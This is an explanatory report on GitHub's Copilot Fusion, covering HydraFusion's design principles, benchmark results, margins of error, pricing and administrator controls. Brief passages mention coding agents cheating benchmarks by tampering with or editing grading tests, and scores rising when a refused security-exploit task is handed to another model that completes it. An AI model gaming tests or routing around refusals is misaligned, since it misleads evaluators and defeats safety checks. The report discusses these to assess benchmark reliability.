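Using several models creates problems that don't arise with a single model. One model can get stuck while another waits for it, a reviewer might change the files it is supposed to review, and a canceled job might leave a change half finished. GitHub built HydraFusion around five principles to prevent such failures.

The first is complete accounting, which means HydraFusion adds up the cost of every step, including rejected drafts, reviews, retries and fallbacks. In the cascade with the careful judge, counting only the strong model's work would give an average cost of 3.8 instead of 6.0 and greatly overstate the savings.

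Each step also has a time limit and can be canceled, so a cheap model that keeps running the same failing test can't use up money indefinitely. GitHub hasn't published the limits.

Reviewers work in isolation and without tools. The models that write code share the user's workspace and need the usual permissions to act there, while a reviewer can only read what the system gives it and respond. This prevents the reviewer from modifying the project and lets it judge the draft independently. However, it can't check anything for itself, whereas a human reviewer who suspected a second copy of the shipping rule would search for it.

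If a workflow fails validation or the user cancels it, HydraFusion applies none of the proposed changes to the project. For the shop, this prevents the website from having the new rule while the test still checks for the old one. It's hard to tell how strong this protection is, because GitHub hasn't said what validation involves. It could include running the project's tests, or only confirm that every step finished properly.

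The last principle is the check of the workflow and its models before the work begins.

GitHub published these principles for the research preview. According to the launch note, Fusion uses HydraFusion's orchestration, so the principles probably still apply, but the note doesn't repeat them.

Combining models doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Thornton likes having a second model challenge a change but still wants the project's own checks to pass. He works with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from written descriptions and can first show a plan of what it will do. He writes that agreement between two models on a Terraform change is very little evidence that it will produce the plan he expects.

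### What the user can see

Users of auto in Copilot Chat could hover over a response to see which model had written it, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection*. When several models work on one task, the user may want to know which model wrote the code, which one reviewed it and whether the judge rejected a first draft.

HydraFusion's software records each step's role, outcome, cost, duration and diagnostic information. GitHub described this record as internal in the September post. The user gets one response and one set of changes, however many models worked on them.

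On September 30, GitHub updated HydraFusion to show each step more clearly and to report progress more often so that users could tell a long task was still running. Thornton notes that Fusion users in the Copilot app can follow the steps as well as see the list of models, which helps them understand why a session cost more than expected.

This shows that a cascade escalated a task, but it may not show why a judge accepted a bad draft. If the shop found the bug in its app a month later, its developers would want to know which model had approved the change and what it had looked at. GitHub's notes on Fusion don't mention a way for customers to get the full record.

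### Other products called Fusion

At least three other AI products use the name Fusion. All of them combine models, but they divide the work differently.

The closest competitor is Devin Fusion, part of Cognition's coding agent Devin. Cognition describes it as a frontier lead model with a cost-efficient "sidekick". According to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), the lead model hands suitable parts of the job to the cheaper one but keeps control of decisions, and the system can switch models mid-session. Artificial Analysis tested it with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead model and GPT-6 Luna as the second model.

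Devin Fusion roughly reverses Copilot's cascade. It starts with the expensive model, which passes work down to a cheaper one, whereas Copilot starts with the cheap model and brings in the expensive one if the judge rejects the result. For the shipping bug, Opus 5.5 could decide that the rule needs to change wherever it occurs, and have GPT-6 Luna find the places and write the tests. The customer pays for the expensive model on every task, even a trivial one. In return, a strong model decides which work is easy, and it can look at the project first.

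Keeping the decisions with one model also addresses a problem that Cognition has identified when several agents work separately. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues quote the company as saying that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." If one agent fixed the website and another the app, the first might decide that free shipping starts at $50 before tax and the second at $50 after tax, even though each change would look reasonable by itself.

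The product OpenRouter tested is also called Fusion. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion*, the product sends the user's question to a panel of models at the same time, and each can search the web. A judge model then compares their answers, looking for agreements, contradictions and gaps, and writes the final answer from that analysis. OpenRouter recommends it for research and for questions where a mistake would be worse than paying for a few extra answers. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) introduces a similar panel and judge, also called Fusion, for companies that run their own router in front of a mix of models.

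"Judge" also means different things in Copilot and OpenRouter. Copilot's judge checks whether a single draft is good enough. OpenRouter's combines several answers, so it has to wait for every model on the panel to finish, even when the first answer was already right. Combining answers works well for research questions, where a good paragraph from one answer can go next to a good paragraph from another, but less well for code, because two correct fixes for the same bug may change different files in ways that don't work together.

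## How Copilot Fusion performs in tests

Copilot Fusion came first in the latest independent ranking of coding agents, which Artificial Analysis published on December 4, 2026. *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it led 17 agents by one point at its Max effort level, at about a third of the cost of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The cost advantage is large and appears in several tests, but the lead in quality is small enough to be luck and comes mostly from one kind of task.

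The costs in this section are API prices, which software companies pay per token. A Copilot customer's bill can differ.

### GitHub's tests of HydraFusion

GitHub released the first results in September, comparing the HydraFusion preview with Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks. TerminalBench 2.1 consists of multi-step jobs on a command line. DeepSWE requires fixes that depend on several files in a large codebase. CheckpointBench replays conversations from real Copilot sessions. GitHub measured quality as the share of tasks that the grader confirmed as correct, and included every model call in the cost, even for rejected drafts.

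| Benchmark | Quality compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

HydraFusion saved the least on DeepSWE, which GitHub considers more demanding than TerminalBench. A cascade could explain this, because a cheap model fails more often on hard tasks and the customer then pays for two attempts. This is a guess, since GitHub hasn't published how often HydraFusion used each workflow.

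### The Coding Agent Index in October

Artificial Analysis tested Fusion Max on the day of its release. Its Coding Agent Index scores a whole agent, meaning the harness together with its models, and averages three benchmarks with equal weight. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the details. In the October version, the three were:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 command-line tasks. Judging by their names, they range from repairing a payments pipeline to transcribing choral music.
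- FrontierCode v1.1, with 100 changes to real open-source projects. The grade depends on whether a maintainer, someone who runs the project, would merge the change.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 questions about how a piece of software works. An answer has to meet about ten separate criteria on average, and missing one means failure.

An agent attempts each task three times, and the score is the average. Attempts that crash or run out of time count as zero.

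| | Copilot Fusion Max | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Devin Fusion with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| FrontierCode score | 51 | 56 | 54 |
| Cost per task | $5.59 | $11.42 | $8.00 |
| Tokens per task | 7.2 million | About 14 million | About 10 million |

Fusion scored 71 on Terminal-Bench, slightly ahead of the others, and 57 on the questions, where Artificial Analysis described it as lagging. It trails Claude Code by two points in the index and by five on FrontierCode. Claude Code averages 62 and scored 56 on FrontierCode, so its other two scores must average about 65, compared with 64 for Fusion. Most of the difference between the two agents therefore comes from FrontierCode.

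FrontierCode is probably the most relevant of the three for a team that wants an agent to open pull requests. If the web shop's shipping bug were one of its tasks, the graders could fail an agent that fixed the website but didn't make the mobile app follow the new rule.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which also sells Devin, one of the competitors in the table. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, and Claude Code beat Devin on them in October, so there's no sign that Devin gets special treatment. Still, the tests that make up a third of the index come from a competitor of GitHub.

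### What the last two points cost

At October's prices, 100 tasks would cost $559 with Copilot Fusion, $800 with Devin Fusion and $1,142 with Claude Code. If each index point represents one more success per 100 tasks, Devin Fusion and Claude Code would each complete two more tasks than Copilot Fusion. That assumption is only roughly true, because the three benchmarks have equal weight but different numbers of tasks. The two extra successes would cost $241 with Devin Fusion (about $121 each) and $583 with Claude Code (about $292 each), compared with an average of $9.32 per success with Copilot Fusion.

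On these numbers, choosing Claude Code over Copilot Fusion makes sense only if a failed task costs the company at least $292, for example in a programmer's time. Devin Fusion would be the better alternative, since it reaches the same score at a lower cost.

Claude Code led by five points on FrontierCode, which tests whether code would pass a maintainer's review. If the difference in cost per task were the same there, each extra success would instead cost about $117.

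### Fewer tokens or cheaper ones

In the October test, most of Fusion's savings came from using fewer tokens, although it is supposed to save money by sending work to cheaper models. Cost divided by tokens was about 78 cents per million tokens for Fusion and Devin Fusion, and 79 cents for Claude Code. Franzen concluded that the savings came at least in part from doing less model work, and the similar rates suggest that nearly all of them did.

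Fusion may still have used some cheaper models. The average also includes discounted cached text, and a system that switches to a cheaper model loses that discount for a while, which can offset the model's lower price.

Fusion may have needed fewer tokens for several reasons. In its December 7 post *Copilot Fusion* (2026), GitHub says that Fusion also sets the reasoning effort for every turn, and a model that reasons less writes less text.

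The harness, rather than the choice or combination of models, may also explain some of Fusion's advantage over Claude Code. In an earlier study, GitHub ran the same models in Copilot CLI and in their makers' own agents, with the same settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Copilot CLI used fewer tokens than Claude Code on all five benchmarks and solved about as many tasks.

Running Opus 5.5 alone in Copilot CLI would show how much of the saving comes from the harness and how much from Fusion's choice of models. If it cost $7.00 per task there (an invented figure), the harness would account for $4.42 of the $5.83 saved and the choice of models for only $1.41. A customer who already uses Copilot has the better harness, so switching to Fusion would save them only the $1.41.

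### Terminal-Bench 4.1 in November

On November 17, GitHub announced that Fusion Max had joined the public leaderboards for Terminal-Bench 4.1, hosted by Stanford, Harbor and the Laude Institute. It solved 71.2% of the tasks, 5.4 points more than Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. GitHub said it cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2.

Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, but it corrects graders that had rejected valid solutions and makes it harder for an agent to cheat, for instance by tampering with the test.

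The 88% figure depends heavily on how Fable was set up. If Fusion costs 57% less than Opus and 88% less than Fable, Fable must have cost about three and a half times as much as Opus. In Artificial Analysis's December ranking, Fable cost only 23% more than Opus, although that ranking also covers other tasks and may have used different settings.

GitHub also compared Fusion only with expensive models. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, recorded the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard on October 6 on its page *AI Coding Agent (2026)* (2026). Claude Code with Opus 5.5 ranked first, solving 64.8% of tasks at $14.30 per task. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, solved 58.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol at $1.92 per task. A customer could therefore save 87% by switching from Opus to a single cheaper model, with a score 6.6 points lower.

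If Opus still cost $14.30 per task in November, Fusion's 57% discount implies a price of about $6.15. That is three times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. Fusion scores 13 points higher, so each additional solved task costs about $33. Many companies would gladly pay that, but Fusion's advantage over a cheap model is that it solves more tasks, while GitHub mostly advertises savings.

### The December ranking

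By December, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 2.1 of its index, with Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a new FrontierCode of 132 tasks. Faisal gives the scores and costs of the top three agents:

| Agent and model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Fusion Max | 60 | $4.13 |
| Google's Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

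Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max cost $12.61. Fusion had closed the gap in the index but still trailed Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, 46 points to 49. 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that Fusion led only on Terminal-Bench and that scores from the old and new versions of the index can't be compared directly.

Scores on the questions about software can be compared between the versions because the questions and their grading didn't change. Fusion averages 60 overall, with 71 on Terminal-Bench and 46 on FrontierCode, so its score on the questions must be about 63, up from 57 in October. GitHub added models to Fusion in the meantime, which may have helped, but 凤凰网 notes that the public data don't show which update put Fusion in first place.

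The drop in Fusion's cost from $5.59 to $4.13 is harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis also changed how it calculates cost. It now assumes that each model reads its typical share of text from its cache, instead of using the share measured during the test. This could understate the cost of a system that often switches models and loses its cache. The effect may be small, because GitHub reports a cache hit rate of 95% for Fusion on the index, which Faisal says ties the best among the top five agents.

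### Savings claims that are easy to confuse

At launch, GitHub and Microsoft promoted three different savings. Two other claims, one from September and one from December, are both 67% but come from different tests.

| Claim | Source of the figure | Compared with | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 51% lower cost | Artificial Analysis, October | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Coding Agent Index v2.0 |
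| About 40% less time | GitHub, October | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Coding Agent Index v2.0 |
| Up to 77% lower cost | GitHub's own runs, promoted by Nadella | Several frontier models | DeepSWE |
| Up to 67% lower cost | Artificial Analysis's December costs, promoted by Nadella | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Coding Agent Index v2.1 |
| 67% lower cost | GitHub, September | Opus 5 | TerminalBench 2.1, for HydraFusion |

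The 51% is the best-supported of the three launch claims, because an outside firm measured both costs and published them.

The 40% figure refers to time, and GitHub presents it as a result from the same index. Franzen observes that Artificial Analysis's article on the launch doesn't include completion times. However, Artificial Analysis's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* has a chart of average time per task, which outsiders can use to check such claims. A time saving is plausible, since Fusion used about half as many tokens.

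The 77% figure comes from tests GitHub ran on DeepSWE with Copilot's harness. According to Franzen, who cites a report by the journalist Ken Yeung, Fusion High and Max beat comparable frontier models by up to 8.7 points and cut estimated costs by as much as 77%. Each figure is the maximum across several comparisons, so the two may come from different ones. For example, Fusion might have cost 77% less than an expensive model it barely beat, and scored 8.7 points higher than a cheaper one.

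The results also differ sharply from September's, when HydraFusion trailed Opus 5 on DeepSWE by 1.5 points and saved 36%. GitHub improved the system in between, but the models it compared against also changed. Artificial Analysis can't clarify the reason for the difference, because it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in its index in October.

Nadella's December claim of a saving of up to 67% is correct for Opus 5.5. The saving is 40% against Gemini 4 Neon, which scored only one point less than Fusion.

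### How much of the difference is luck

A benchmark with few tasks gives an uncertain score, just as a poll of 66 people would. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Terminal-Bench, with 66 tasks and a score of 71%, this gives a margin of about 11 points in either direction. If results vary between attempts, running each task three times reduces the margin, at best to 6 points, as much as tripling the number of tasks would. If the agent solves the same tasks every time, the margin stays at about 11 points.

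| Test in October | Tasks | Fusion's score | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 71 | ±6 to ±11 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 100 | 51 | ±6 to ±10 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 57 | ±5 to ±9 |
| Whole index | 290 | 60 | ±3 to ±6 |

(These are rough estimates that treat every task as a simple pass or fail.)

These margins of error overstate the uncertainty in comparing two agents that attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. But the uncertainty is still large, since Fusion's 5.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.1 amounts to fewer than four of the 66 tasks. If Fusion and Opus 5.5 got different results on 15% of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 9 points for a single run.

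The two-point deficit in October and the one-point lead in December are therefore both close to a tie. The five-point deficit on FrontierCode could be luck too, but Fusion also trailed on the new FrontierCode in December, which makes a real weakness more likely. Luck is unlikely to explain cost differences of a half or two-thirds.

HydraFusion's results have the same problem. Its 4.9-point gain on TerminalBench 2.1 amounts to a little over four of 89 tasks. Its 1.5-point loss on DeepSWE amounts to fewer than two tasks, based on the 113 in the versions that Artificial Analysis used. GitHub hasn't published the number of tasks in CheckpointBench.

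In the study of its harness, GitHub showed how much such scores vary. It ran each combination of agent and model at least five times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.0 and plotted the spread. The results for Copilot and its competitors overlapped for nearly every model, and GitHub concluded that the differences were within the variation between runs. It didn't report the spread for HydraFusion's results or for Fusion's Terminal-Bench score in November.

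### Tuning on the test

GitHub tried many versions of HydraFusion and published the best, using the same benchmarks it had used for tuning. Picking the best of many versions makes luck a bigger factor in the published results.

If ten equally good configurations have scores that vary by about 3 points from run to run, the highest score will on average be 4.6 points above their true level by chance, almost as much as HydraFusion's 4.9-point gain on TerminalBench 2.1. GitHub hasn't said how many configurations it tried or how much their scores varied, so the actual boost from chance could be smaller or larger.

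GitHub responds that it optimized across all three benchmarks together rather than for any one of them. It also acknowledged that TerminalBench 2.1 was relatively saturated, meaning that agents already solved too many of its tasks for it to distinguish them well, and included DeepSWE partly for this reason. HydraFusion did not beat Opus 5 on the other two benchmarks, which fits the suspicion that part of its gain on TerminalBench came from luck or tuning. The savings of 36% to 67% are harder to explain by luck or tuning.

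### The dispute over the baseline

When GitHub published the HydraFusion results, some programmers online objected to its choice of Opus 5 as the baseline. One called it disingenuous to claim "frontier" quality without comparing HydraFusion with Anthropic's stronger Fable model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another replied that GitHub had also tested Sol, and that the results still favored HydraFusion, though by less. GitHub names Sol as a second baseline, but its summary table covers only Opus 5.

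GitHub ran all the models at medium reasoning effort. This keeps the comparison equal but leaves out combinations a customer might choose, such as a cheap model at high effort. One programmer wrote that GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest effort was very good and very cheap, and that simple instructions were enough to have Sol direct it.

Another objection was that extra software around a model can raise its score without a second model. A programmer described placing a small program between a harness and Qwen3.8-27B, a free model. The program prompted the model to continue when it got stuck and to try again when an answer was cut off. He reported results about 10% better on a subset of two coding benchmarks. If that result is reliable, a fair comparison for Fusion would be a single model with equally good supporting software.

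Others in the discussion didn't see the point, because customers use complete products and care only about what they achieve for the price. A customer choosing between Copilot and Claude Code does need to compare the complete products, but finding out whether combining models is worthwhile requires keeping everything else the same.

### What outside tests fix

In its November note, GitHub argues that independent leaderboards let customers compare agents on the same tasks under the same rules. These leaderboards fix several problems with the HydraFusion tests. Outsiders set the rules, and the competitors are current models, including Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis also checks for cheating and gives zero to an agent that looks up the published solution or edits the tests used to grade it.

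Outside tests can't fully prevent tuning, however. Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are public, and GitHub had already tuned HydraFusion on an earlier version of the benchmark. Fusion leads on Terminal-Bench but trails on the new FrontierCode, whose tasks are secret. Tuning could explain this difference, but so could Fusion being better at command-line work.

Refusals might also contribute to Fusion's lead. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and models often refuse these. An attempt that ends in a refusal scores zero, but if the agent switches to another model and finishes, the result counts. Fusion can fall back on models from several companies. Artificial Analysis publishes each agent's refusal rate, which puts an upper limit on how many points Fusion could gain this way.

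The outside tests described here also cover only part of what Fusion does. They all used Max, so they provide no evidence about High or about Standard, which never combines models. The index gives an agent one task at a time, while many programmers work in long conversations. CheckpointBench includes conversations with several turns, but GitHub built and ran it.

### Evidence from users

Programmers' experience could fill some of these gaps, but so far it is mostly anecdotal. In GitHub's launch note, AT&T engineer Hari Pokhrel credits Fusion Standard with improving token efficiency across the company but gives no figures. A Microsoft engineer quoted in the HydraFusion post found its reasoning "at or better than Opus". Both comments appeared in GitHub's own announcements, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Thornton's account of daily use is more independent, but it is based on impressions rather than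 a controlled comparison.

A company could run a better test on its own work by giving 200 past bug reports with known fixes to Fusion Standard and to one inexpensive model in the same harness. Programmers would then review the changes without knowing which system wrote them. The margin of error on each score would still be about 7 points, so the test could detect a large loss of quality but not a small one. The difference in cost would probably be clear after far fewer bug reports.

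## Who can use Copilot Fusion and what it costs

Every Copilot plan includes Fusion, even the free one. GitHub charges for the tokens that Fusion's models use, so a customer's AI credits limit how much work they can give it.

### From tokens to AI credits

GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists up to four prices per model. They cover *input*, the new text the model reads; *output*, the text it writes; *cached input*, text it has already processed; and, for some models, *cache write*, which is storing text for reuse. GitHub adds up these charges and converts the total into AI credits at one cent per credit.

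The table shows the cost of a job like the earlier example, in which an agent makes 50 calls and reads two million tokens in total as its record grows steadily to 80,000 tokens. The calculation assumes that the model writes 20,000 of those 80,000, that all new text is billed at the cache-write rate, and that every later reading comes from the cache.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Example job |
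|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 | 4 credits |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 59 credits |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 78 credits |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20.00 | 118 credits |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 | 392 credits |

(Prices are per million tokens.)

The same job costs about 100 times as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-6 Luna. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol have the same prices except for cached input, but the job costs a third more with Sol because most of an agent's input is text it has already processed.

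Autocomplete doesn't use credits and remains unlimited on paid plans.

### The switch to usage-based billing

Until June 2026, Copilot plans included "premium requests". According to GitHub's explanation of the old system, each interaction with a model used one request times a multiplier, which was higher for more powerful models. The length of the interaction didn't matter, so a question about a short function used as many requests as one about a huge file.

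On April 27, GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge for actual usage instead. The change took effect on all plans on June 1, according to a release note that also introduced spending limits for individual users (GitHub, 2026). Annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers could keep the request system, with new multipliers, or switch to monthly billing and get a partial refund.

Businesses felt the full effect only in September, because GitHub had given them extra credits for the first three months. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculated that included usage fell from $30 to $19 per seat on Copilot Business and from $70 to $39 on Copilot Enterprise, while subscription prices stayed the same. A team that used $30 of credits per Business seat would have paid $19 per seat in August and $30 in September.

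Heavy users complained of large bills. In *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026*, Chen (2026) described people who relied on agents and reported paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscription. Teams that used both autocomplete and agents paid a total of $200 to $600 per developer per month. These figures come from the heaviest users, so they don't show what most customers pay. Chen also found that team leads responded by sending tasks to cheaper models, which Fusion does automatically.

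GitHub had also paused new sign-ups for individual plans, and the pause was still in place when the new billing began. From September 1, GitHub (2026) gradually reopened Copilot Business and Enterprise to new customers who pay by credit card or PayPal, but required payment for each seat before the user got access.

### What a Fusion task costs

GitHub charges for each model Fusion uses at that model's standard rate, with no separate charge for Fusion itself. For a limited time, paid plans get 30% off. The discount for auto model selection was 10%. GitHub's launch note gives no end date for the 30% discount.

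Fusion Max cost an average of $5.59 per task in Artificial Analysis's October tests. That equals 559 credits, or about 391 after the discount, if GitHub charges the model providers' own token prices, which Artificial Analysis uses to calculate costs. GitHub (2026) confirmed in September that it bills GPT-6 Astra at its provider's list price. GitHub probably does the same for the other models in Fusion's pool, but it doesn't state this in its price list. Even if it charged 10% more than the providers for every model, the average task would cost only 615 credits before the discount.

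The next table shows how many such tasks each paid plan covers. The prices and allowances come from Inferse's *GitHub Copilot in 2026*, which copied them from GitHub's site in September. The Business and Enterprise figures match GitHub's documentation.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits | Fusion Max tasks with the discount | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,500 | About 4 | About 3 |
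| Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 | About 18 | About 13 |
| Max | $100 | 20,000 | About 51 | About 36 |
| Business | $19 per seat | 1,900 | About 5 | About 3 |
| Enterprise | $39 per seat | 3,900 | About 10 | About 7 |

Benchmark tasks are long and hard, so a plan covers many more everyday requests than benchmark tasks. Some models are available only on the more expensive plans, so Fusion may have fewer to choose from on Pro. The Copilot Max plan is unrelated to Fusion's Max effort level.

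Individual plans include more credits than their price would buy. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the base credits match the subscription price and never change, while the rest is a "flex allotment" that GitHub can adjust as the cost of AI changes. On Pro+, the flex allotment is 3,100 of the 7,000 credits. Unused credits expire at the end of the month.

The 30% discount makes Fusion look cheaper than it will be later. With the discount, the October task costs 66% less than with Claude Code and Opus 5.5 at API prices, instead of 51% less. The discount also hides the cost of failed drafts. In the earlier cascade example, a task that needed both models cost 22% more than sending it straight to the strong one. With the discount, it costs 15% less than choosing the strong model by hand. When the discount ends, every Fusion task will cost 43% more, and a team that has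 budgeted 391 credits per task will need 559.

### Why a team may save less than the benchmark suggests

The 51% saving applies to a customer who would otherwise run Opus 5.5 at its highest setting on every task. Franzen points out that the benchmark costs are not an estimate of what a company will pay.

Many teams already use cheap models for easy work. Suppose a team spends 10,000 credits a month, half on Opus 5.5 for hard tasks and half on cheap models for easy ones. If Fusion halves the cost of the hard tasks and changes nothing else, the bill falls to 7,500 credits, a saving of 25%. If the programmers then delegate a third more work because it has become cheaper, the team gets more done but the bill returns to 10,000. Something similar happened in GitHub's trial of HyDRA, the router behind auto, where each request became slightly cheaper but people sent more of them.

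AT&T's experience may be another example. In the company's customer statement, Hari Pokhrel also credited Fusion Standard with "preserving capacity for higher-value work." If AT&T's developers used that capacity, the extra work used credits too, so the company's bill could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. GitHub published the statement on the day it released Fusion, so Pokhrel must have been describing an earlier version.

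Long sessions can also cost more than the benchmark's separate tasks suggest. When a conversation with GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half. Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 input tokens. GitHub found that when auto changed models partway through a session, costs rose "without ample improvements in quality".

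More delegated work also means more code to review. Copilot's automatic code review uses credits and, since June, minutes on GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs. GitHub estimates that the average review costs $0.25 at the Lite setting, $1.50 at Balanced and $10 at Max. On September 28, GitHub changed the default from Lite to Balanced. For a team that gets 200 reviews a month and never changed the setting, the estimated cost would rise from $50 to $300 a month, which could cancel out what the team saves with Fusion.

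### Where Fusion is available

At launch, Fusion worked in four of the programs where people use Copilot. On November 17, GitHub added it to the website, Visual Studio and trial versions of its phone apps.

| Since October 28 | Since November 17 |
|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | github.com |
| GitHub Copilot app | Visual Studio |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | GitHub Mobile beta for iOS |
| JetBrains code editors | GitHub Mobile beta for Android |

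GitHub promised support in the regular phone apps "shortly". Neither announcement lists Eclipse or Xcode, two code editors in which auto was available.

### Copilot for GitHub Enterprise customers

Since October 28, a company can give everyone with a GitHub Enterprise Cloud license the same features and models as Copilot Enterprise with no per-seat charge, according to GitHub's plan descriptions. People without that license can get the same access through Copilot Standalone for $10 a month. Neither option includes credits, so the company pays for usage from the first request.

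So far, only customers who work with an account team at GitHub or Microsoft can sign up, according to *GitHub Copilot*, a page of personal notes on the product. Constantin reported that customers would soon be able to sign up on their own. Existing Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise subscribers can keep their plans or switch whenever they like.

For licensed users, the new arrangement never costs more than Copilot Enterprise for the same usage. A Copilot Enterprise seat costs $39 a month and adds $39 of credits to a pool shared by the whole company. GitHub charges one cent for each credit beyond the pool. The subscription is therefore a minimum payment. A company with 400 seats pays $15,600 a month even if its programmers use only $12,000 of credits, while under the new arrangement it would pay $12,000. If they used $20,000 of credits, it would pay $20,000 either way.

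Wider use could raise the cost above that of the old subscription. If that company has 1,000 licensed employees, the 600 who had no Copilot seat could get access too. If they use $10 of credits each, they add $6,000, bringing the total to $18,000.

For people without a license, the older Copilot Business plan is cheaper than Copilot Standalone if their usage exceeds $9 a month. Standalone costs $10 plus usage, while Business costs $19 and includes $19 of credits.

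### What administrators control

Companies use settings called model policies to control which AI models their employees can use, and Fusion can only pick from the models those policies allow. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 stays off for Copilot Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator turns it on (GitHub, 2026). The model requires data retention by default, which some companies may not accept for their code.

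Administrators at large companies can also block a model for Fusion alone. For example, they could remove GPT-6 Astra from Fusion's pool because of its price but still let programmers select it manually for hard problems. Blocking too many models limits Fusion, because a cascade needs both a cheap model and a stronger one.

They can also make Fusion the default at any effort level. If the default is Max, a programmer who never changes it could spend several times as much on routine work as with Standard. GitHub's launch note describes no way to forbid the higher levels, so programmers could still choose a more expensive level than the default.

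An administrator can cap credit use by setting one budget limit for every user, with exceptions for some. The limit covers all of a user's credits, including those that come with the plan. When someone reaches it, Copilot stops working for them even if the company still has credits left, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. Copilot doesn't switch automatically to cheaper models when a user reaches the limit, so Fusion won't make the last credits of the month last longer. In the new arrangement for GitHub Enterprise, autocomplete keeps working when the budget runs out, but chat, code review and cloud agents stop.

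### Knowing which model handled which code

A programmer who picks one model knows which model wrote the code, but with Fusion several models may have shaped it. Most programmers will gladly accept this if the code works, though some companies have reasons to care which models were used.

If a contract forbids a company to send its code to a certain AI provider, an administrator can use model policies to block that provider's models, and Fusion can't use them. It is harder to trace a model's past work. If the company learned that a model had often written insecure password checks months earlier, it would want to find every change that model had made. Fusion lets a user see which models worked on a response, but checking thousands of old responses one at a time isn't practical.

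GitHub must keep at least some of this information to bill for each model. Customers would have most of what they need if they could export the kind of internal record GitHub described for HydraFusion and match it to their commits.

GitHub chooses the model for Copilot's code review and doesn't disclose it, so a company can know which model wrote a change without knowing which one reviewed it.

For now, a team could use Fusion for ordinary work and choose a single model by hand for code that handles passwords, payments or medical records. The team would give up Fusion's savings on that code, and would still need to write the model's name in each pull request to make it searchable later.

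## GitHub's coding agents and where Fusion fits among them

When Universe opened, Copilot customers could run a coding agent in a code editor, in a terminal, on GitHub's servers, through a desktop app or inside their own software. The task may be the same in each case, but the options differ in where the agent works, who monitors it and what it returns.

| | Where the agent works | Who watches | What comes back |
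|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode | The user's computer, in the editor | The user, throughout | Edited files |
| Copilot CLI | The user's computer, in a terminal | The user, unless they let it run freely | Edited files and command results |
| Cloud agent | A temporary computer on GitHub's servers | Nobody has to | A branch, usually with a pull request |
| Copilot app | The user's computer or a cloud sandbox | One user, over several sessions | Changes to inspect, or pull requests |
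| Copilot SDK | Wherever the developer's software runs | Whoever the developer puts in charge | Whatever the software produces |

### Agents on the programmer's computer

Agent mode needs the programmer's "active participation", according to Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. If she asks it to fix the web shop's shipping bug, it corrects a line and adds a test in the files she has open. She still has to create a branch, commit, push and open the pull request.

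Copilot CLI does the same kind of work for people who prefer typing commands. It left its trial phase on February 25, 2026, according to htekdev's *Every Build, Every Feature*, a third-party list of its releases. By default it can access only the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. GitHub's *Application card*, which describes how Copilot's agents work and what can go wrong, adds that the CLI asks before it changes a file or runs a command that may be dangerous.

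Users can grant some or all of these permissions in advance. In autopilot mode, they typically grant all of them so that the agent can finish without stopping to ask. Users who want to keep control while away from their desks can follow and steer a CLI session from the website or a phone, a feature GitHub (2026) announced in May.

Permission prompts only help if someone reads them. An agent that makes 50 calls to fix the shipping bug might ask for permission a dozen times, and a user who approves everything out of habit is hardly safer than one who runs the agent on autopilot. GitHub warns that the agent may suggest commands that delete files or format a hard drive, and holds users responsible for what they allow.

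### The cloud agent

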